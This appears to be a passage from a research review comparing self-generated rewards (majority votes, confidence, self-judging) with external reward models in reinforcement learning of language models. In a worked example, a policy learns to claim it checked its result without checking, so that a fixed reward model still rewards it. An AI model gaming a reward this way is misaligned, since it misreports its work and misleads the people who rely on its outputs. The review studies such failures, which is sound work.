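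Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where almost none of its majority votes were right. Over the run, the share of rollouts giving the most common answer rose towards 100 per cent, and accuracy fell from 0.8 per cent to zero. He and colleagues found gains, but they measured accuracy on other problems, so the two results don't conflict. In both experiments, the policies became more certain of wrong answers on the problems used for training.

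Since a policy cannot detect its own bias from its votes, Wang and colleagues address only the errors that come from too few rollouts. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, learns from pairs of responses and updates more cautiously on questions with a weak majority. It matched or beat the best competing label-free method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, although in two of those 24 every method collapsed. The benefit was greatest where TTRL did serious harm. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 53.6 per cent before training, 46.0 after TTRL and 64.7 after PC-Dr.DPO.

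### Trusting disagreement more than agreement

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TTPO*, base a training method on the lucky hit. On AIME 2026, Qwen3-1.7B's majority vote was wrong for about 85 per cent of prompts, but about 79 per cent of the rollouts that disagreed with a wrong vote were also wrong. They conclude that penalties for disagreeing with the vote are usually deserved and that rewards for agreeing with it usually are not.

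TTPO samples 64 rollouts for the vote and trains on eight, four that agree with the majority answer and four that disagree. It applies a GRPO penalty to the disagreeing rollouts, but only on the half of their tokens that look most like confident mistakes. For the agreeing rollouts, it replaces the ordinary reward with token-by-token scores from a copy of the policy that has been given the voted answer, and it trains the policy to imitate that copy.

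| Policy | Before training | TTRL | TTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.0 | 40.2 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.4 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 63.0 | 65.3 |

These are average accuracies on three mathematics competitions. The gains over TTRL are consistent, but each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, and identifying that checkpoint requires labels.

The asymmetry is weaker than it seems, because the other 21 per cent of disagreeing rollouts were correct and were penalized anyway. In the example with shares of 5 and 2 per cent, 98 per cent of disagreeing rollouts are wrong and should be penalized. But penalizing all disagreeing rollouts also makes the correct answer less likely. If the policy learns each answer separately, the lost probability goes to the voted answer, the only one not penalized. Penalties alone would therefore move the policy toward the same wrong answer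 as TTRL does on this question.

TTPO's advantage probably comes from something else, perhaps its selection of tokens or the imitation step. Wang, Lu and colleagues note that the copy uses the model's "thinking" mode, which produces long written reasoning, and that imitating it can teach useful habits even when the voted answer is wrong.

### Giving minority answers some credit

Another fix is to stop giving every minority answer a reward of 0. Du and colleagues' method does this, and averaged over five benchmarks, it beat TTRL by 2.6 points with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 2.0 points with Qwen3-1.7B.

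A simplified version, in which an answer's reward is its probability, shows why this can work. Suppose the 93 per cent of scattered answers in the example are 93 different answers at 1 per cent each. The average reward is then 0.0122. The correct answer's reward of 0.02 is above that average, so it gains probability, and the covariance becomes slightly positive (+0.00016). But the most common wrong answer gains probability about 12 times as fast, so the correct answer's gain may only be temporary. If the policy instead gives the wrong answer half the time and the correct one 20 per cent of the time, the average reward is at least 0.29, and the correct answer loses probability from the start.

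CoRE tries to let a minority win outright. It treats the rollouts as a network and links those that give the same answer. A link is stronger if the two responses reason in similar words and the policy was confident in both. An iterative procedure then finds the group whose members support one another most. Without the adjustment for confidence, a correct group of $n$ rollouts beats a larger wrong group of $m$ only if

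$$c_{\text{correct}}>\frac{m-1}{n-1}\,c_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $c$ is the strength of the links within a group. With eight correct rollouts against 24 wrong ones, the correct group's links have to be 3.3 times as strong. The confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured reduces this to slightly less than one, so the minority can win. If the policy is more confident in its wrong answers, the adjustment works against the correct group instead.

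Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE improved accuracy over the untrained model by an average of 21.7 points, against 20.4 for majority voting. It did better than voting in 27 cases, equally well in two and worse in 13, with differences ranging from 7.5 points better to 4.6 points worse. In three learning curves, it reached majority voting's final accuracy in 54 to 70 per cent fewer steps. So the votes contain information that counting them misses, but recovering it added only about a point on average.

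### Comparing the reasoning behind the answers

Wu and colleagues' method groups the rollouts by final answer, takes one response from each group and shortens it to its main steps. The policy then compares these candidates and chooses the most plausible one as the label, so an answer with two votes can beat one with 20. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 29.1 to 55.8 per cent, 9.1 points more than with TTRL. This gain is much larger than the average gain from CoRE, although it is a single result that Wu and colleagues chose as an example.

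This repair replaces the assumption that the most common answer is right with the assumption that the policy can recognize a right answer it rarely gives. The new assumption can fail in the same systematic way. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tested how well language models check mathematical solutions step by step, including solutions that the researchers had altered. On one measure, GPT-OSS 20B's score on altered solutions fell from 76.3 per cent with a single judgement to 32.0 per cent with a majority vote over several. Voting had made the model apply a wrong rule more consistently. After fine-tuning on the checking task, voting helped Qwen3-14B find the faulty step, so the benefit of voting depended on whether the model could already judge well. Checking the vote with outside tools avoids this dependence, but then the reward no longer comes from the policy alone.

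## Direct comparisons of self-generated and external rewards

Researchers mostly tested these repairs against ordinary majority voting. Testing whether a policy's own reward can beat an external one requires training the same policy on each and changing nothing else, and few experiments come close to that. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compared majority votes with the reward model ArmoRM. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a policy's judgements of its own writing with those of a larger model. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards based on the probability a policy gave to a reference answer with rewards from a rule-based check and a trained verifier.

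| Policy | Its own reward | External reward | Test | Score with own | Score with external | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Majority vote | ArmoRM | GSM8K | 61.0 | 48.7 | Weights, choice of problems |
| Llama-3-8B | Majority vote | ArmoRM | MATH | 17.4 | 18.1 | The same, plus extra problems |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Majority vote | ArmoRM | ZebraLogic | 17.0 | 11.3 | The same, plus extra problems |
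| Qwen3-4B | Own overall grade | Grade from Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | 78.2 | 79.7 | Only the judge |
| Qwen3-4B | Own checklist verdicts | Verdicts from Qwen3-8B | WritingBench | 81.8 | 82.6 | Only the judge |
| Gemma2-2B-it | Probability of reference answer | Rule-based check | Seven benchmarks | 26.0 | 25.3 | Corrections and filtering |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Probability of reference answer | Rule-based check | Seven benchmarks | 42.3 | 38.5 | Corrections and filtering |
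| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of reference answer | Rule-based check | Seven benchmarks | 53.6 | 52.6 | Corrections and filtering |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of reference answer | Trained 1.5B verifier | Seven benchmarks | 53.6 | 52.0 | Prompts and training pipeline |

The policy's own reward did better in six of the nine rows, but the external judge did better in the two rows where only the judge differed.

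### Majority votes against a reward model

Prasad and colleagues sampled eight responses to each maths problem from Llama-3-8B. For the self-generated reward, they paired a response that gave the most common answer with one that gave the least common. For the external reward, they paired the responses that ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. They then trained the policy to prefer the first response in each pair, using DPO with an extra term that raises the preferred response's probability, and repeated the process once with the new policy. The table shows results after the first round.

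The vote had some advantages. The researchers dropped maths problems on which fewer than half of the responses agreed, and they weighted each remaining pair by its margin:

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{votes}(y^+)-\text{votes}(y^-)}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of responses. If the preferred answer gets six votes out of eight and the other gets one, the pair has a weight of 0.625. Every ArmoRM pair had a weight of 1. The vote-trained policy also practised on extra problems written by a related model, from the first round on MATH and from the second on GSM8K. ArmoRM had an advantage too, since its training data included the training problems of both benchmarks.

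Voting keeps most of its lead over ArmoRM on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the weights are equal. After the first round, the equal-weight run scored 58.5 and the ArmoRM run 48.7, with about the same number of training problems (5,300 and 5,500). But the lead nearly disappears if each policy answers by majority vote over eight responses. The ArmoRM-trained policy scores 70.0 and the vote-trained one 71.5, a difference within the sampling error of a test with 1,300 questions. So after one round, both policies could find about the same number of right answers, but the vote-trained one gave them more consistently. In the second round, the ArmoRM-trained policy's voting accuracy fell to 61.3, while the vote-trained policy's was nearly unchanged at 71.1.

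On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, voting worked only because it left most problems out. Only about 600 of the 6,700 training problems passed the agreement test. When the researchers lowered the threshold so far that any answer among eight would pass, the vote-trained policy scored 15.4 after training on 6,700 pairs, while the policy trained with ArmoRM on 6,400 pairs scored 18.1. With the stricter threshold and a second round of training, the vote-trained policy scored 19.7. Disagreement among responses therefore seems to be useful mainly as a sign of which problems to skip. However, the comparison gave ArmoRM no equivalent way to skip doubtful problems, and the researchers chose the voting threshold using labelled development problems.

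ZebraLogic consists of logic-grid puzzles, which were unfamiliar to ArmoRM. Training on ArmoRM's scores slightly lowered the policy's score on whole puzzles, from 11.6 to 11.3, while one round of training on votes raised it to 17.0. Prasad and colleagues also checked how well each reward ordered pairs of responses. ArmoRM ordered more pairs wrongly than the vote on all three benchmarks, and on ZebraLogic the vote ordered 12.3 per cent more pairs correctly. The vote's clearest wins came where it made fewer mistakes, so these results do not support the idea that a *less* accurate self-estimate can train a policy better.

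Training on pairs chosen by vote scored slightly lower than training on pairs chosen by true answers. After two rounds, votes gave 63.9 on GSM8K and 19.7 on MATH, against 64.3 and 20.3 for true answers. The best GSM8K result, 66.6, came from using true answers where they existed and votes on the newly written problems.

### A policy that judges its own writing

ACE-RL trains models to write long texts, such as reports and stories. Chen, Sun and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-4B scored 81.76 on WritingBench when it judged its own work, compared with 79.65 when the larger Qwen3-8B was the judge. But the two judges used different scoring methods. The larger one gave each text an overall grade, while the smaller one checked it against a list of requirements. The paper also reports the other two combinations:

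| Judge | Overall grade | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model as the policy | 78.16 | 81.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.65 | 82.56 |

When both judges use the same scoring method, the external judge does better, by 1.5 points with overall grades and 0.8 with checklists. Switching from grades to checklists adds 3.6 points when the policy judges itself and 2.9 with the larger external judge. The self-judging policy's advantage therefore comes entirely from the checklist.

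That checklist also came from outside the policy. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model almost 60 times as large as the policy, read each instruction and wrote an average of 5.5 requirements for it. The judge marked each requirement as fully met (1 point), partly met (0.5) or not met (0), and the reward combined the average mark with a length score. The policy contributed only the last and easiest step, deciding whether its text met requirements that a much stronger model had set.

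Still, self-judging achieved about 92 per cent of the improvement that the larger judge did with the same checklist. The size of the judge mattered more for a weaker policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 71.3 with checklist verdicts from Qwen3-4B and 75.7 with verdicts from Qwen3-8B, though neither result involved self-judging.

### The probability of a reference answer

In *RLPR*, the policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The method then replaces that answer with the reference answer and measures how probable the policy finds each of its tokens. If the reasoning leads towards the right answer, the probabilities should be high. The reward is their average, minus the same average without any reasoning, and limited to values between 0 and 1:

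$$\hat r=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i\in y^*}p_i(\text{with reasoning})-\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i\in y^*}p_i(\text{without}),\;0,\;1\right)$$

Here $y^*$ is the reference answer. Averaging the token probabilities makes the reward less sensitive to a single unlikely token than multiplying them would. For example, if one token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the other two stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, but the geometric mean rises from 0.18 to 0.32. The method is not label-free, because the reference answers provide outside information about what is correct.

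Yu and colleagues trained on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. The rule-based check often rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. On 50 such questions with responses judged by humans, it scored a correct response above an incorrect one only 61 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A verifier model trained for the purpose reached 69 per cent, and the probability reward did better than both. As with the majority vote on logic puzzles, the reward that gave better training results was also more accurate.

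The reward's accuracy also did not depend on the policy supplying the probabilities. In this test, even Qwen2.5-0.5B's probabilities separated correct responses from incorrect ones better than the trained verifier did, although another model had written the responses. The important ingredients may be the reference answer and a flexible way of comparing it with the response, and an external model could provide both just as well.

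The training results of *RLPR* also reflect a filter that discards questions whose rewards vary little across rollouts. On TheoremQA, a set of science questions, the full method scored 55.4, the method without the filter 52.5, and the rule-based check 52.2. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the scores were 56.5, 55.1 and 54.9, in the same order. Without the filter, the probability reward barely beats the rule-based check, so a fair comparison would have to give the rule-based run the same filter.

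The same study tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned from majority votes on the MATH-500 questions. It scored 82.1 on those questions, against 76.5 for the policy trained with the rule-based check, but its average over all seven benchmarks was lower, at 50.4 against 52.6. The two policies trained on different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, but it shows how much the choice of test can matter.

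### Replacing human labels with a model's own

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a model's own judgements to train a separate reward model. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for a set of labels that are easy to predict from one another and do not contradict each other. It tries to maximise

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta\big(y_i\mid x_i,\,D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

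where $D$ is the labelled set, the sum measures how well the model predicts each label from the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ balances the two. Without $I(D)$, the method could simply give every example the same label, which would be perfectly predictable. The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, resolves any contradictions, and usually keeps the change if the score improves.

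The researchers labelled 5,000 pairs of responses in this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. A third reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored the two assistants about equally on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. It also learned faster during reinforcement learning.

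This is good evidence that a model's own labels can replace human ones, but weaker evidence about a policy's own rewards, because the reward model was a separate network trained in advance. Every comparison with human labels also depends on how good those labels are. When human annotators had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written, they were right 60 per cent of the time. Models trained or prompted with labels from the new method reached 80 per cent, the same as with true labels. The model's labels worked better than human ones in that test because they were more accurate.

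The method also fails if the model has no information about what people want. Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which poem was better. Its labels led to results no better than guessing. Human labels or a few examples would easily have conveyed the preference.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to moral judgements, starting from 4,000 examples the model labelled itself. The resulting reward model was right 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of the time, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels.

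### A good judge may still be a poor teacher

Other comparisons test only how well a self-generated reward ranks answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence as a Reward*, took the average probability a model gives to the tokens of a final answer, ignoring the reasoning before it. They tested this on RewardMATH, where the scorer has to pick the one correct solution out of ten:

| Scorer | Correct choices (%) |
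|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity of the whole solution | 2.07 |
| Guessing | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grade out of five | 13.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "Yes" or "No" verdict | 16.56 |
| ArmoRM | 20.50 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama3.1-8B | 22.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, confidence in the final answer | 27.12 |
| Internlm2-7b-reward | 37.27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, confidence in the final answer | 40.17 |

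Confidence in the final answer beat most of the trained reward models, but the best reward model clearly beat the confidence score of a model the same size. The same Qwen model scored between 2 and 27 per cent depending on how the researchers derived a reward from it, so it makes little sense to treat "the model's own reward" as a single measure.

The table suggests that the raw log-probability of a response does not outperform trained reward models, although Fu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that it can. Perplexity, which is based on the log-probability of the whole solution averaged over its tokens, did much worse than guessing. Only the probability of the final answer worked well.

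RewardMATH also uses solutions written by 14 other models, so it does not measure how well a policy ranks its own outputs. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, picking the one with the most confident answer gave 72.2 per cent accuracy. An ordinary majority vote gave 78.2 per cent, and weighting the votes by confidence raised that by only one point, to 79.2.

A further experiment shows that the highest-scoring answers are not always the best to learn from. Du, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B only on correct solutions, selecting those whose answers had either the highest or the lowest confidence scores. The low-confidence solutions gave clearly better results on MATH-500, whichever of three models supplied the scores. They may have contained more that was new to the policy.

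The study's closest equivalent to a training comparison uses DPO. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs based on its own grading of its solutions raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 71.2% to 74.0%. Training on random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, identified by true labels, raised it to 73.0%. This is a rare case of a self-generated reward beating true labels, but the difference is only five problems out of 500, and true labels did slightly better on GSM8K (92.3% to 92.1%).

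### When likelihood replaces a scoring head

Confidence rewards read a score from the probabilities of words, while most trained reward models add a scoring head, a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared these two designs, using the same language model, preference data and loss for both:

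$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle\qquad\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The explicit reward is the representation $h_{x,y}$ multiplied by the weights $u$ of the scoring head. The implicit reward, which DPO trains, is how much more probable the response has become since training began, scaled by $\beta$.

The implicit version tends to learn which words are preferred rather than which meanings. Suppose a model answers a question with "agree" (probability 0.5), "concur" (0.3) or "disagree" (0.2), and the training data label "agree" as better than "disagree". If only the final layer changes, a small training step raises the raw score of "agree" and lowers that of "disagree" by the same amount. Because the probabilities must still sum to one, the log-probability of "agree" rises by 0.7 times that amount, while that of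 "disagree" falls by 1.3 times and that of "concur" by 0.3 times. The model now gives "concur" a lower reward, although it means the same as the preferred answer. A scoring head would probably raise the reward for "concur", because the network represents words with similar meanings in similar ways.

Razin, Lin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses, assuming fixed representations. The implicit reward model fits its training data perfectly but never does better than guessing on pairs of tokens it has not seen. The explicit reward model can rank those pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

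With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. The researchers trained implicit and explicit reward models to prefer four ways of expressing agreement over four ways of expressing disagreement. Both learned the original wordings perfectly. When they paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still got every pair right, but the implicit models got only 2 per cent right.

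The difference was smaller with ordinary data, and sometimes went the other way:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
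| RewardMATH | Mathematics in a different style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models also separated good and bad responses by wider margins, which increases reward variance and should speed up learning. But the study measures rankings and does not train a policy with either reward.

Both reward models learned from outside preferences, so these results compare ways of expressing a judgement, not sources of judgement. A majority vote avoids the problem with wording because it compares only final answers. A policy that judges its own answers in words may avoid it too, since reward models trained to answer "Yes" or "No" behaved much like those with a scoring head.

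One experiment in the study also gives some support to self-judging. Pythia-1B learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, although the model could not produce any correct routes. A policy can therefore learn to judge answers it cannot write, at least when it is trained on outside labels.

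### Would any reward have helped?

A policy may improve during training for reasons largely unrelated to its reward. The best-known example is from *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Shao and colleagues. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, nearly three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from training on the true answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and most of the Qwen model's gains vanished on AIME 2025.

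In theory, random rewards have no average effect, for the same reason that a baseline has none. One explanation for the gains is the clipping in GRPO, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.05 stops gaining at 0.06, but one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. Clipping may therefore favour what the policy already tends to write. For the Qwen model, this includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which often helps it solve mathematics problems.

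Other researchers consider this effect too small to explain the gains, which they have also seen in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy rather than teaching the policy through the reward.

The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. Accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that an instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

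Gains from random rewards matter especially when evaluating self-generated rewards, because votes and confidence scores also strengthen what a policy already tends to do. If a model improves with random rewards, a gain from majority voting does not show that the votes contained useful information. TTRL's best-known result used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved greatly with random rewards.

Another possible explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have been in its training data, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that Qwen2.5-Math's developers acknowledge possible contamination from close similarities between MATH's training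 and validation sets.

Contamination could make a self-generated reward look better in two ways. Like any other reward, a self-generated one can raise the trained policy's test accuracy by bringing out memorised answers. Contamination may also improve the reward itself, because a model will be more confident in an answer it has memorised. RewardMATH is built from MATH-500 problems, so this could have helped the Qwen models in the confidence experiment against reward models based on other language models. The majority-vote comparison with ArmoRM is less exposed, since it used Llama models, and Prasad and colleagues chose the base version for mathematics because the instruction-tuned one might already have been trained on the answers.

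A weak starting point can exaggerate the gain even on new questions. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, training with the probability reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6. But the released instruction-tuned version of the same model already scored 49.0, so much of the improvement may come from learning to follow instructions and present answers properly.

### What a fair comparison needs

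Pan and colleagues list several things that can obscure the effect of a reward, including the training algorithm, the selection and labelling of data, and the way the policy samples its answers. The experiments above suggest more specific controls:

- Both runs should start from the same policy and use the same prompts, algorithm, number of rollouts and number of updates. Researchers should put equal effort into tuning each run and also report the total computing cost, because a vote needs extra samples and a reward model needs its own training.
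- Any filter or weighting should apply to both rewards. If one method can skip uncertain problems, the other should have a similar option.
- When the reward comes from a judge, the researchers should test every combination of judge and scoring method, as Chen, Sun and colleagues did. Otherwise a better checklist can look like a better judge.
- The report should count all outside information, including reference answers, checklists from stronger models, and labelled problems used to choose settings or checkpoints.
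- A run with random rewards and one that rewards only the correct format would show how much the policy improves without information about correctness.
- The tests should include questions written after the policy's training data were collected, and the experiment should cover several model families. Besides the untrained policy, the baselines should include an instruction-tuned version and the untrained policy's majority vote.
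- Researchers should measure how accurately each reward ranks the policy's own outputs throughout training. Without this, a win for the self-generated reward cannot show whether it taught better despite being less accurate or simply because it was more accurate.
- Open-ended tasks need a grader unrelated to either reward, preferably with human checks. A policy may otherwise win by learning the preferences of a judge that resembles the grader.

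Detecting small differences between rewards also requires repeated runs and enough test questions. If a policy answers three quarters of 500 questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.9 percentage points. On a 30-problem contest with 40 per cent accuracy, it can be as high as 9 points. Comparing the policies question by question can reduce this uncertainty, but many published differences between rewards are only a point or two.

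## Should the reward change as the policy changes?

A reward model that suits a policy at the start of training may suit it less well later, because training changes the policy, and Razin and colleagues proved that different policies can need different reward models. Rewards based on the policy's own votes, confidence scores or self-judgements change along with it. This keeps them relevant to what the policy now writes, but it also carries the policy's mistakes into the next round's rewards.

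### Three rounds with a fixed and a moving reward

Suppose two copies of a policy train on maths problems for three rounds. One learns from a fixed reward model, which gives high scores to solutions that end by checking their result, because nearly all such solutions in its training data were right. The other learns from majority votes. On each of two questions, its most common answer starts with a probability of 40 per cent. That answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second, where the right answer starts at 30 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72, the full update for a KL penalty of strength 1.

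| At the start of round | Fixed reward model: solutions that end with a check | Vote: right answers, first question | Vote: right answers, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% | 18% |
| 3 | 100%, many of them empty | 83% | 8% |

The policy learns well from the reward model in the first round. By the second, most solutions end with a check, so their scores hardly differ and the policy has little left to learn from them. By the third, the policy has learned to write that it has checked the result without checking anything, and the reward model still rewards this. The vote doesn't go out of date in this way, but each round has made the next vote more lopsided, and the wrong answer's share of the vote on the second question has grown from 40 to 83 per cent.

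Retraining the reward model on labelled solutions from the second round would teach it that a check no longer distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones. A reward can therefore stay up to date without coming from the policy.

For one self-generated reward, the effect of letting it move has an exact formula. Fu and colleagues reward a response by the logarithm of its probability under the current policy, and they also reset the reference policy to the current one in each round. Compare this with a reward that always uses the starting policy's probabilities, with the same resets. If every round reaches its optimum, then after $T$ rounds

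$$\pi_T^{\text{fixed}}(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+T/\beta}\qquad\qquad \pi_T^{\text{moving}}(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,(1+1/\beta)^T}$$

With $\beta=1$ and three rounds, the exponent is 4 for the fixed reward and 8 for the moving one. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02 under the fixed reward, and 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.001 under the moving one. Both rewards favour the same response, so updating the reward concentrates probability on that response faster but adds no information about which response is right. A moving reward can be more accurate than a fixed one only if training makes the policy a better judge.

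### Does a policy become a better judge of itself?

Zuo and colleagues argue that updating the reward as the policy changes helps, because vote accuracy and single-answer accuracy rose together on AMC. They attribute this partly to TTRL taking new votes during training, which gives later updates better labels. But training on labels fixed at the start could also have improved the vote, if learning from some questions helped the policy answer others. A run with fixed labels would show how much the new votes add.

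An older experiment measured judging directly. Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B on human-written examples, then ran two rounds in which the model learned from its own grades. They compared its grades with human rankings, and its responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model | Pairs ranked as humans ranked them | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructions only | 65.1% | – |
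| Also trained on examples of judging | 78.7% | 9.9% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 80.4% | 15.4% |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% |

The model became a better judge without any further examples of judging, perhaps because judging is a form of following instructions. But the largest gain, 13.6 points, came from 1,630 judging examples that the researchers had filtered for agreement with human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds together added 3.0 points. The test set contained only 541 examples, so a gain of one or two points could be due to chance. The model also got slightly worse in the last round on another measure, how often humans had ranked a response first when the model gave it full marks.

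The doubled win rate also calls for some caution, because the responses grew to 2.3 times their original length and GPT-4, which judged them, may favour longer ones, though the researchers also preferred the later models in a small blind comparison. The gains were smallest in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually but stopped too early to see when.

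Later researchers tried to fix both weaknesses. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole responses. Another method, Meta-Rewarding, also trains the model as a judge by having it grade its own grades. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), this method's judgments agreed with those of GPT-4 and human evaluators clearly better than the original method's did, but the gains slowed in later rounds. The survey suggests that the model's responses had drifted away from human-written ones. If so, even a policy that judges its own responses can become outdated as a judge, because its standard for a good response may still come from its first examples.

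A second survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), is more pessimistic. It cites evidence that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge and concludes that human preference data are still necessary.

### Self-generated, or only up to date?

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, the Challenger, generates tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them. An external reward model, Skywork-V2, which is twice as large, scores the answers. After each round, the reward model is trained on unlabelled pairs of new responses. The method assumes that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer. It also assumes that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

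An earlier method, R-Zero, uses the same two roles but rewards the Solver by majority vote. The table shows average scores at each method's best checkpoint:

| Reward | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Majority vote (R-Zero) | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| Reward model, frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Reward model, updated every round | 54.4 | 20.8 |

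The run with a frozen reward model matched the run with an updated one for three rounds and then levelled off, while the updated run improved through all ten. Majority voting, whose reward also changes with the policy, peaked after two rounds. Updating the reward model clearly helped, but a reward from the policy itself did worse than an external one that never changed.

The comparison with voting is confounded because the two methods choose their training tasks differently and voting can't score essays. The reward model's developers had also trained it on a large set of preferences, which gave it outside knowledge. The comparison between the frozen and updated reward models is much better controlled.

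The labels behind the updates were far from perfect. Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the responses, and it preferred the Solver's answer to the Challenger's 88 per cent of the time in the first round and about 66 per cent later, as the tasks became harder. The assembled answer won only 21 per cent of its comparisons in the first round and did not win most of them until the fourth, though it later won 70 to 80 per cent. Yet training without the assembled-answer pairs lowered the final score by 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for training without the Solver-Challenger pairs.

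Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, also update a Skywork-V2 reward model on fresh responses, but the labels come from its own scores. Their method, SAVE, adds a small component that predicts the average score for each prompt under the current policy. Responses well above that average count as good and those well below it as bad, and the reward model learns to widen the difference. The next table shows its average accuracy on six benchmarks, using responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

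| Further training of the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| More old preference data | 76.4% |
| SAVE, with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE, with a policy in training | 77.3% |
| Fresh responses, highest score against lowest | 76.1% |
| Fresh responses, judged against the group's average score | 68.6% |

Using responses from a changing policy instead of a frozen one raised the score by 0.8 points. When the labelling method was poor, these fresh responses did serious harm, a much larger effect shown in the last row.

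The same study tested whether a policy benefits from a reward that changes during its own training. One policy trained alongside the reward model as SAVE updated it. A fresh policy then trained with the finished reward model. These are win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Policy | Original reward model | Changing reward model | Finished reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
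| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16.3% | 17.9% | 20.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.7% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

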